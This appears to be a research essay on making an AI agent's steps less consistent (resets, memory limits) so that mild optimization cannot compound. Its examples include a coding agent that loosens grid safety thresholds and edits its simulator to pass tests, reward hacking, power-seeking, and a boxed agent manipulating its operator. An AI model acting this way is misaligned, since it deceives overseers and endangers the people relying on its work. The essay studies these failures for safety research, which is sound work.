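# Deliberately breaking consistency between an AI agent's steps as a safety measure

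## How many weakly optimized steps can add up to strong optimization

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing one action after another. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the output and edits again. Most agents now run on a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. A step is a bounded piece of an agent's work that results from one choice, such as a single action or a short session.

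Safety researchers have long worried about agents that optimize too strongly for the wrong objective. One remedy, mild optimization, has the agent choose only moderately well each time, and a proof supports it for a single choice. But a long task may take thousands of steps, and if they all push the world the same way, their total effect can be as large as that of one strongly optimized choice. This compounding depends on cross-step consistency, the degree to which separate steps push in the same direction. Consistency is most of what makes an agent useful, but developers can deliberately reduce it in five ways: resetting the agent at intervals, limiting what it remembers, rotating the work among different models, randomizing the objective, or separating the system that plans from the system that acts.

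### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they give the agent a measurable proxy for it, such as the number of unit tests passed or hours without an outage. The proxy works as long as it rises and falls with the real goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once somebody aims at it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy objective rewards few outages and good results on periodic simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which trip when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. Its measured performance improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.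 The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that took random actions on the same codebase would struggle to get a single change accepted and so would do little harm.

A designer who spots this failure can patch the proxy, but Marklund and colleagues worry about how many failures nobody has spotted. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must carry for a fully capable optimizer to pursue it safely. For the coding agent, they put the requirement at millions or billions of terabytes. The proof relies on the strong assumption that knowing how good one outcome is gives the agent no information about the others (or, in a second version, about outcomes outside the same cluster). Real preferences have more pattern than that, so the figure is best taken as a sign that patching will not be enough.

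According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then drives the model towards unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends on superficial features. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example. A model responds to a prompt with a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a "hack" 2% of the time, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy gives weight 0.6 to true acceptability and weight 0.4 to a spurious feature that the hack has in full. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone who sampled ordinary outputs would find the proxy reassuring, since the good answer beats the mediocre one and the hack seldom appears, but an agent that maximizes the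 proxy produces the hack every time.

Proxy and true reward also diverge in real training runs. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models for legal reasoning, the proxy reward climbed from -0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers while the true reward stayed near zero. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The model had learned the surface features that the proxy scored, but its answers were no more correct.

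The harm from optimizing a proxy for a goal depends on how strongly the agent optimizes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, sorts Goodhart's law into four forms that tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. In the mildest, choosing the option with the highest score also selects for lucky noise. In the second, the agent raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In the third, the relation between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values. In the fourth, adversaries deliberately exploit the proxy, and they may stay hidden until optimization is strong. A designer who tests an agent at low power may therefore see only the mildest forms. If power accumulates over steps, the agent can reach the more harmful forms without any single step looking stronger than the ones the designer tested.

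### Choosing less hard

If pressure is the problem, the designer can turn it down. Marklund and colleagues have a result in this direction too, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They model an agent that maximizes its proxy minus a penalty for straying from uninformed behaviour. Under a mild condition, however few bits about the designer's preferences the proxy may carry, some proxy within that budget and some level of pressure above zero will beat uninformed behaviour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a name to the point at which an agent should stop: the hacking threshold, beyond which further optimization distorts the output and brings no gain in true reward. (True reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and later recover. The threshold matters in the case where it rises and then falls.)

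The cleanest proposal for reducing optimization pressure is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its ordinary probability. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents the design as a compromise between imitating and maximizing. If seizing resources scores well on the proxy but hardly ever occurs in ordinary behaviour, the quantilizer will hardly ever do it either.

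The guarantee takes two lines to derive. The top fraction holds a total probability of q, so picking from it alone means dividing each surviving action's ordinary probability by q. Hence

P(a) ≤ p(a) / q

for every action a, where p(a) is its ordinary probability and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now take any harm at all, including one that nobody has thought of, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a does. Summing over actions, the expected harm under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour: ten times for q = 0.1, a hundred times for q = 0.01. Taylor also proved a converse. Among all the ways of choosing that keep expected harm within a factor of 1/q for every possible harm, quantilizing scores highest on the proxy.

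Applied to the three-answer example, the arithmetic gives:

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of the hack | Expected true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 (same as maximizing here) | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection performs better than both imitation and maximizing, but the agent becomes worse than one that does not optimize at all somewhere between q = 0.1 and q = 0.05.

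A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how the specified reward can differ from the true value. Ryan Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, writes the true value of an action as the explicit reward plus an implicit term that the designer failed to specify. If this hidden term is never positive and subtracts k on average in ordinary behaviour, a quantilizer achieves at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If hidden losses are bounded, the designer may as well maximize or imitate. If hidden gains and losses are both unbounded, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. Carey thought experiments were needed to find out whether any task worth doing fits the first case.

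There is also no standard way to build a quantilizer. The reference entry *Quantilization* on the forum LessWrong describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and in a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of a related idea called training a quantilizer an open problem. However, a closely related method, best-of-n sampling, is widely used. A language model drafts n answers and a scoring model picks the best. An answer has only n chances to be drafted, so it becomes at most n times as likely as before, and n plays the role of 1/q. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that with a well-tuned n the method is optimal at producing answers that win pairwise comparisons, provided the scoring model mostly agrees with the true ranking on typical answers. If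 n is too large, the method still falls into reward hacking, which means it finds bad answers that score well. The paper also offers a variant that penalizes unlikely answers and whose performance provably does not decay as n grows.

### What happens to the guarantee over many steps

Suppose an agent quantilizes afresh at each of n steps. Each step can multiply the probability of its action by up to 1/q, and the probability of the whole course of actions is the product of the step probabilities, so a given course can become up to (1/q)^n times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, the maximum factor is ten billion. If the agent instead ranked complete ten-step courses and picked once from the top tenth, the maximum would be ten.

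An agent can actually reach this ceiling. If ordinary steps are independent of each other, a person will take ten top-tenth actions in a row about once in ten billion attempts, while the stepwise quantilizer does so every time. The three-answer model shows a similar gap if real damage follows only when ten answers in a row are hacks. Ordinary behaviour produces such a run about once in a hundred quadrillion tries. At the same q, a quantilizer that picks once among whole courses of action produces one about once in ten quadrillion tries, and a quantilizer that picks step by step produces one about once in ten million.

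A designer could try to restore the old guarantee by making each step milder. To hold the total factor at ten over ten steps, q must rise to about 0.79, so that the agent discards only the worst fifth of its options each time. Over a thousand steps q must be about 0.998, and by then the agent is hardly optimizing. Optimization also accumulates across steps in best-of-n sampling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an upper bound of log n - (n-1)/n on the method's divergence from a model's ordinary distribution, or about 1.4 for n = 10. Divergences of independent steps add up, so ten such steps allow about 14. A single best-of-n choice would need more than three million drafts for its bound to reach 14. Drawing more drafts also makes a rare exploit more likely to appear. If one draft in a thousand contains it, ten drafts will include it about 1% of the time, but a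 thousand steps of ten drafts each will almost surely include it.

The guarantee weakens to the multiplied ceiling only if the steps do harm in combination. Taylor considered two separate games, in each of which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. With q at one eighth, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875, while an agent that quantilizes the pair names two numbers whose sum is at least 1.5. If harm occurs only when both numbers exceed 0.875, the first agent does 64 times the ordinary expected harm and the second does 8 times. But if each number does its own harm and the two harms add, the first agent also does only 8 times the ordinary expected harm, and the factor stays at 1/q over any number of games.

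Taylor's example of harm in combination is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Each choice is ordinarily a coin toss, so no single trade can become more than twice as likely as usual. Another computer records every trade as a bit and, after a million bits, runs the file as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, the result is a disaster to which no single trade noticeably contributed. Taylor did not expect independent quantilization to cause such a disaster and thought it usually safe, but she argued that a designer who assumes that harms add will miss this kind of case. The example also weakens one argument for the original design. MIRI noted that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer, because doing so would look bizarre under the base distribution. That argument applies to a single act of delegation, but not to an agent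 that builds the maximizer through many steps that are each commonplace.

### An argument about chess

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of alignment, proposed a way around the same problem on her shortform, a thread of brief posts. Her proposed assistant performs a series of short quantilizations. The user keeps reporting how likely the task is to succeed or fail, and how soon, if the user carries on alone. Using the user's own habits as the base distribution, the assistant picks a short manoeuvre from among those that should end with the user reporting better prospects, then waits for the new report before picking another. Some actions would make the user more hopeful but leave them worse off, for instance by clouding their judgement. If the user acting alone would take such an action with probability ε during the manoeuvre, the assistant does so with probability at most ε/q,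 which is 5% when ε is 1% and q is one fifth.

A commenter objected that this would fail against a system much smarter than its user. Computers are so far ahead of people at chess that many of the moves both rate highly are ones the human rates highly for the wrong reasons, so the game would keep surprising the human pleasantly. The commenter then imagined an AI for which the best outcome by far is to turn off the stars until the universe is colder. If it were forbidden to take frightening actions, it would find a way to do the same thing that does not look frightening. Kosoy answered that if the user would almost never decide to turn off the stars, a quantilizer would almost never do so either. The commenter replied that turning off the stars is a region of possible futures rather than a single action, and that an AI that ranks every small action by how well it leads there will get there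 through actions that each look ordinary. This is the (1/q)^n problem, and the commenter also noted that the bounds for iterated quantilization are far worse than those for quantilizing the whole game once.

Kosoy replied that the objection misread the protocol. Her assistant does not set a distant goal or plan a path to one. It scores each short manoeuvre only by the user's evaluation at the end. In chess, it would keep steering towards positions that the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone, so it would play much better than the user but worse than an unrestricted engine. The commenter conceded the misunderstanding and added that the scheme "puts a lot of weight on these estimates."

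I think both were right, but about different links between the steps.

Under Kosoy's rule, the score stops at the end of each manoeuvre, so no manoeuvre can be selected for what it sets up fifty manoeuvres later, and steps towards the cold universe are no longer chosen because they lead there. The risk of corruption also grows more slowly, because the ceilings of ε/q add instead of multiplying. At 1% per manoeuvre, though, a hundred manoeuvres still exhaust the guarantee, unless the user's fresh reports reveal trouble in time. The same user also scores every manoeuvre. If that user consistently overrates a certain kind of position, every manoeuvre leans a little towards it, and together they can lead to an outcome that nobody aimed for.

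### Why a small shared lean goes so far

A random walk shows how much a shared bias among steps matters. Suppose a walker takes 400 one-metre steps along a line, each either forward or back. If every step goes the same way, the walker ends up 400 metres from the start. If a fair coin decides each step, most of the steps cancel out and the typical distance is about 20 metres, the square root of 400.

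Between these two cases lies partial agreement. Let r be the correlation between any two steps, 0 for independent steps and 1 for identical ones. The square of the total displacement is a sum of n squared steps, each equal to 1, and n(n-1) products of different steps, each equal to r on average. The typical distance (strictly, the root of the mean square) is therefore

√( n (1 + (n-1) r) ).

With n = 400 and r = 0.1 it comes to about 128 metres, more than six times the independent figure. The gap widens as the walk gets longer:

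| Correlation r | Distance after 400 steps | Distance after 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 45 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 12,650 |
| 1 | 400 | 40,000 |

If the steps are independent, the distance grows with the square root of n. With any fixed positive correlation, however small, it eventually grows in proportion to n, because the independent parts of the steps cancel while the shared part accumulates. Even a slight shared lean produces such a correlation. If chance fixes one direction for the whole walk and each step follows it 55% of the time, r is already 0.01. If each step follows it two times in three, r is roughly 0.1.

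Large cuts in the correlation between steps produce much smaller cuts in the distance covered. On a long walk the distance is close to n√r, where n is the number of steps and r is the correlation between any two of them, so a measure that removes nine tenths of the correlation still leaves about a third of the distance. To make the correlation's contribution negligible, r has to fall well below 1/n, which gets harder with every step the agent takes. Shortening the run over which steps stay correlated helps more than making each pair of steps slightly less alike.

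The walk is a simplified model. It makes every step the same size and treats distance from the start as the danger, but an agent can do serious damage in one step, for example by deleting the only backup. Useful work also requires distance, so a walker that never gets more than 20 metres from the start represents an agent that accomplishes little.

### What keeps the steps aligned

An agent's steps can be consistent without any plan to make them so. The simplest reason is that the same weights produce them. Two running copies of a model that share no messages will still tend to interpret a situation the same way and make the same mistakes.

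The context carried from step to step is a more visible link between them. A model's context is the text it can see while it works, including its instructions and earlier actions. A plan that enters the context at step 3 can still influence step 300. Persistent memory, which the agent writes to and later sessions read, can carry a plan over longer gaps.

Steps can also be linked by a common instruction or evaluator, the link that remained in Kosoy's protocol. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between proxy and true quality as a property of the evaluator, and optimization pressure as how aggressively the whole system searches against that evaluator. On this view, a developer could replace every agent in the system without changing the gap.

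Even steps with different objectives may converge on the same means, because money, computing power and wider permissions help with almost any task. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision-makers its results cover, so weak optimization alone does not remove the tendency to seek power. Although a base distribution may well assign a very low probability to a seizure of control, it will not do so for a request for one more file permission, and an agent can make that request at many steps for many unrelated reasons.

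Finally, each step starts from the world as the previous one left it, so traces such as a half-finished script can steer the next step in the same direction, much as a memory would.

The five measures cut different links:

| Measure | Same weights | Carried context or memory | Common instruction or evaluator | Means useful for many ends | Traces in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the agent | No | Yes, unless a persistent memory survives | No | No | No |
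| Limiting memory | No | Partly: whatever fits the limit survives | No | No | No |
| Rotating models | Partly: similar training leaves similar habits | No, if the handoff carries it | No | No | No |
| Randomizing the objective | No | No | Yes, as far as the objectives really differ | No | No |
| Separating planner from executor | Only if the two are different models | Partly: the executor sees only what the planner passes on | No: the plan becomes a common instruction | No | No |

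The handoff in the third row is the information that one model deliberately passes to the next. Only randomizing the objective directly affects the quantilizer's arithmetic, because redrawing the objective at each step can lower the factor for any action that only some of the objectives rank highly. But an action that helps with nearly all of them keeps its full factor of 1/q at every step, so the entry for this measure in the fourth column is still "No".

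## Resetting the agent after each episode

A reset ends an agent's session and starts the next one with an empty context. The steps between two resets form an episode. Whatever existed only in the context disappears when the episode ends: half-formed plans, the record of what the agent has tried, and any pressure that has built up from a long run of feedback pointing the same way. The next episode begins with a fresh instance, meaning a new running copy of the model. But the new copy has the same weights, usually gets the same instructions, and starts from files that the old copy changed. (Many agents also have stores that survive a reset, and coding agents often write a handoff for their successor.)

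The random walk gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that steps within an episode have correlation a, that steps in different episodes have correlation b, and that each episode lasts m steps. After n steps the typical distance is

√( n (1 + (m-1) a + (n-m) b) ).

A walker that takes 40,000 one-metre steps with a = 0.5 and no resets ends up about 28,300 metres from its starting point. With a reset every 20 steps and no correlation between episodes, the distance falls to about 650 metres. If the fresh copies share a slight lean, so that b = 0.01, the distance is about 4,050 metres, and resetting after every step would only reduce it to about 4,000. Once episodes are short, the distance depends almost entirely on how much separate episodes still agree.

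### Short memory and short-sighted goals

Clearing the context limits what an agent can remember. A developer can also try to limit what the agent works towards, by designing or training it to value only the reward it gets within the current episode. Either limit can exist without the other. If training has rewarded an agent for results that take weeks, clearing its context does not undo that training, and each fresh copy may work out the same long plan again from the same instructions and files. An agent can also remember all its past episodes and still place no value on anything after the current one ends.

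*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent of this last kind, called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The only way out is a door with a button. Pressing the button ends the episode before the door opens, and any actions left in the episode earn no reward. The next episode starts only when an operator goes in and begins it, which locks the door again.

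BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize only the current episode's reward. Suppose it sees a way to talk the operator into giving it control of a data centre. The operator would have to leave the room to do so, and by then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed. The plan therefore adds nothing to the reward BoMAI maximizes, however clever the agent is. An ordinary reward maximizer gains from outside power because it can use that power to secure its reward for the rest of its existence.

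BoMAI keeps the complete history of earlier episodes instead of resetting its memory, and uses that history to improve its model of the world. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from watching. Cohen and colleagues prove that these episodes become rare and that the agent's reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would have earned.

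### What the sealed room has to guarantee

The argument assumes that the room leaks no information while the door is closed, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. Meeting the last condition takes so many hypotheses that nobody could run the algorithm, and its designers offer it as a theoretical model for more practical systems.

A less obvious difficulty is that outside influence must earn nothing in the agent's model of the world as well as in fact, because the agent acts on its model. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and the agent might form the hypothesis that its real reward is whatever that cell ends up containing. It could then expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting some process that later alters the cell. If nobody has ever altered such a cell, this hypothesis fits all of the agent's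 experience as well as the correct one does.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing memory use. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory to predict what happens during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of those events, which takes memory that a model can save by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make a model about a thousand times less likely at the outset.

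The proof assumes that every dangerous hypothesis that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the true one. If so, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The evidence for the assumption is thin. On a public leaderboard of learning agents, those that scored above the median used more memory in larger environments. The guarantee also covers only the long run. For the early episodes, there is an informal argument that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

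Another worry is that the agent could blackmail the operator by threatening harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward now. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This defense works against an open threat, but less well against a bad answer that the operator believes and takes out of the room. BoMAI earns reward for being convincing, and correctness counts only as far as the operator can judge it. If similar operators misjudge the same things in every episode, the answers that leave the room will share the same bias, even though the agent chose none of them for its effect on later episodes.

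Most working agents have no sealed room like BoMAI's. A coding agent that resets every hour can still send messages, change permissions and start other programs within the hour, so it can benefit from influencing the outside world before the episode ends. Resetting it divides its work into episodes, as in BoMAI, but without the barrier that makes the episode's limits effective.

### Incentives that reach into the next episode

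BoMAI is short-sighted by definition, because the quantity it maximizes doesn't include later rewards. Most agents instead get their behaviour from training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training meant to produce short-sighted agents does so. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change an algorithm causes in its own future inputs.

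Their simplest test for agents is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | -½ | -1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more in the current round but one point less in the next, regardless of what it did in the previous round. The learner is set to ignore all future reward, so each round is in effect its own episode and the agent should always defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent is giving up reward now to increase reward in a later episode.

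An ordinary learner passed almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner's own updates still ignored the future, but the selection among learners took it into account. An agent that switches to defecting gains half a point in the first round and loses half a point in every later round, while one that keeps cooperating stays at zero, so selection on recent scores tends to keep the cooperators.

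The same failure can occur without selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. An agent that mostly repeats its last action will usually cooperate after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defect after defecting, for a reward of -½, so cooperation looks better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time. These runs needed a contrived start, with one bad experience of defecting already in memory and a cooperative move before the first round. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect.

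The proposed remedy is context swapping. Several learners rotate through an equal number of copies of the environment, so anything a learner does to improve future rounds benefits whichever learner arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

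Swapping agents between copies of their environment did not work in a more realistic test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site whose recommender learns to predict which articles users will click. Showing users a topic increases their interest in it, and users who like what they see come back more often. The recommender can therefore raise its accuracy either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Population-based training made recommenders more accurate, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The user base typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Adding swapping to population-based training did not significantly change this drift. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuited to this task because the copies of the site develop different audiences that require different predictions. Real deployments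 are more like the news site than the prisoner's dilemma, since a company has one codebase and one set of customers, with no interchangeable copies to rotate agents through.

Developers who reset their agents can recreate the outer selection without meaning to. If they compare several prompts or models by their results over a month and keep the best, they favour those whose earlier episodes improve the results of later ones. This can happen even if no instance remembers earlier episodes.

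### Why fresh copies drift the same way

An agent can act consistently across separate episodes even when nothing rewards it for doing so. If one model processes a text, a fresh copy processes the result, and so on, each copy applies the same bias.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts a result about iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior, meaning the beliefs they held before seeing any data. Each learner sees some data d, picks a hypothesis h with probability p(h|d), and then produces new data with probability p(d|h). In the long run, these alternating draws reproduce the joint distribution p(h)p(d|h), in which each hypothesis appears with its prior probability p(h) and the data that started the chain no longer have any influence.

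A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and every learner begins by giving A a probability of 80%. Each learner passes on a one-word message that matches its own conclusion 90% of the time. Start the chain with someone who holds B:

| Links after the start | Chance that the learner holds A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 80% |

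The first learner usually follows the evidence and holds B. By the tenth link, the chance of A has returned to the prior, the same as if the chain had started with A. Someone who tested only single links would see a mild bias and could easily miss that it eventually returns the chain to the prior.

Chains of people behave in much the same way. In a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues, also described in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, people converged on a rising straight-line relationship between two quantities within one to four generations, whatever relationship the chain started from. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that neural networks in general are not ideal Bayesian learners, and this applies to language models too. But later work found similar dynamics in learners that do not use Bayes' rule, because the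 process requires only imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran such chains with language models. Each fresh instance received a text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it, and passed only its output to the next instance. Six models, three instructions, 20 starting texts and five repeats gave 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

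Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero whatever the starting text. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. To measure how strongly the texts converged, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value after 50 steps from its initial value. A slope of 1 would mean that the differences between the starting texts remain in full, and a slope of 0.2 that only a fifth of them remains. For every combination of model, instruction and property, the fitted line implied a fixed point towards which the texts move.

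The pull was strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. This matters for agents because open-ended work leaves more room for a model's own preferences. A single step also predicted the final result poorly. In one set of chains, Mistral-7B's output looked less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine generations Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

More randomness at each step can vary the wording a great deal, but it does not reliably stop the text from drifting in one direction. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase a sentence 50 times with no memory of earlier versions. When the model always chose its most probable next word, the chain soon settled on one sentence or cycled through a few. One model alternated between "beginning" with a prologue and "starting" with one. When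 the model chose its words partly at random, it produced many more different sentences. But in the tests by Perez and colleagues, more randomness strengthened the pull on a text's general properties when models rephrased the text or took inspiration from it, and had no clear effect when they continued it.

These experiments used fairly small models on writing tasks, and the drift they found was often harmless or even welcome, as with toxicity. Something similar seems to happen with software. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of models that repeatedly rewrite programs, cites evidence that code converges in structured ways when a model repeatedly refactors it. The effect also depends on the instruction. According to *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), repeated paraphrasing can draw texts together, while repeated negation can drive them apart.

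### Work that outlasts the session

In all these chains the text links the episodes, and an agent's files do the same. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured what happens to a document that passes through many separate sessions. They gave 19 models editing tasks from 52 professions, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per category. A new session then had to reverse the edit, so a perfect model would restore the original exactly. After 20 sessions, three of the strongest models available that spring had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average over all 19 models was 50%. After 100 sessions, GPT 5.4, the best of the models tested for that long, scored below 60%.

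Every session started with a clean context, but this did not stop the damage from accumulating. However, the damage showed little sign of a common direction. About 80% of it came from occasional rounds in which the document lost at least a tenth of its score, while other rounds were nearly perfect. Errors like these make the work worse without adding up to the pursuit of a goal. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that checking steps in production systems can reduce the problem, and that Python files lost less than 1% on average.

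A loop becomes more dangerous when an agent revises each version in response to an evaluator's score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge gave scores and comments, the author revised, and the cycle ran five times. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, whose scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues also describe a separate experiment in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic.

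The essay experiment provides some of the clearest evidence that clearing the context can help. Pan and colleagues had another copy of GPT-3.5 score the same essays without seeing the earlier exchanges, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore came from the accumulated dialogue, not just from the model's taste in essays. When the author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. But when both saw only one previous round, the judge's scores still drifted from the human ones. Whether they saw the same history mattered more than how long it was, so a reset that gives both the same short history may not remove the problem. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and both models are now old.

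### Resets in chat products

The best-known reset in a consumer product is the limit Microsoft placed on its Bing chatbot in February 2023, soon after its launch. People had reported odd and even disturbing replies, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic. Microsoft expected little inconvenience, since most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

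Within days of capping Bing Chat sessions, Microsoft raised the limit to six turns per session and 60 per day, as Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*. gHacks reported a further increase to eight turns per session in *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. According to gHacks, in long sessions the model sometimes mixed up the user's questions, the search results and its own answers. A reset removes this confusion completely, because the confusion exists only in the context.

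Much longer conversations have since become possible. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of transcripts from a user whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, October 2026), a user's account, describes a story written with Claude models over more than 6,000 messages in one chat. The app kept the chat going by replacing older messages with a summary at least six times, which is a partial reset. In late September, the model forgot recent scenes and filled one gap with a wrong guess.

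Forced endings have not disappeared, though. In *ChatGPT z nowymi ograniczeniami. Wszystko dla naszego dobra*, Banasiak (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced several new protections, one of which is that ChatGPT will interrupt conversations automatically. ChatGPT also still loses track of instructions in long conversations, which Parvez (2026) lists among its main faults in *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*.

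### When a reset makes the steps agree more

Developers usually reset an agent because long sessions can make it drift from its instructions, and a reset brings it back to them. A reset can therefore increase consistency between steps. Suppose an agent moves one metre per step. With a fresh context, it moves in the direction its instructions favour three times out of four, but after 40 steps it moves at random. Over 400 steps, it gets about 20 metres in the favoured direction on average without a reset, and 200 metres with a reset every 40 steps.

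The extra 180 metres are good if the instructions give the agent a sound objective, because it then does more of the intended work. But the coding agent that kept an electricity grid's outage figures low by loosening the safety thresholds was following its proxy all along. A fresh copy with the same proxy would start with slightly looser thresholds than its predecessor did and have the same reason to loosen them again.

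## Limiting what the agent can remember between sessions

Clearing an agent's context accomplishes little if the agent reads notes from that session in the next one. This persistent memory may hold facts about the user, lessons from earlier tasks, full logs of past work, or reusable scripts that the agent wrote. The software around the model either loads the whole memory into each session or searches it for entries that match the new task. A developer can limit what goes into the memory, how long it stays there and who may write it.

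The random walk gives an idea of what a limit could achieve. Suppose each session moves one metre in whatever direction the memory records. With probability p, the memory loses that direction before the next session, and the agent picks a new one at random. Sessions that lie k apart then have correlation (1-p)^k, and after n sessions the typical distance is about

√( n (2-p) / p ).

If the walker's memory never loses its direction, the walker ends up 10,000 metres from the start after 10,000 sessions. If it loses the direction once in a hundred sessions on average, the distance falls to about 1,400 metres, and at once in ten sessions it falls to about 440. A limit on memory can therefore help a great deal without erasing much, provided it reliably ends each run of sessions in the same direction. The calculation assumes that the sessions have no other bias in common and that the agent cannot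 renew an entry that is about to disappear.

### Six limits and what can get past them

| Limit | What it blocks | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| No store | Every memory entry | Files and other traces of earlier work |
| Expiry dates | Old entries | Entries that a later session renews or copies |
| Size caps | Long or numerous entries | A short instruction, if the agent keeps it |
| Read-only memory | New entries from the agent | Whatever the store already holds |
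| Entries written only by people | Direct writing by the agent | Claims by the agent that people believe and write down |
| Fixed fields in place of free text | Free-form plans and instructions | Wrong or biased values in the permitted fields |

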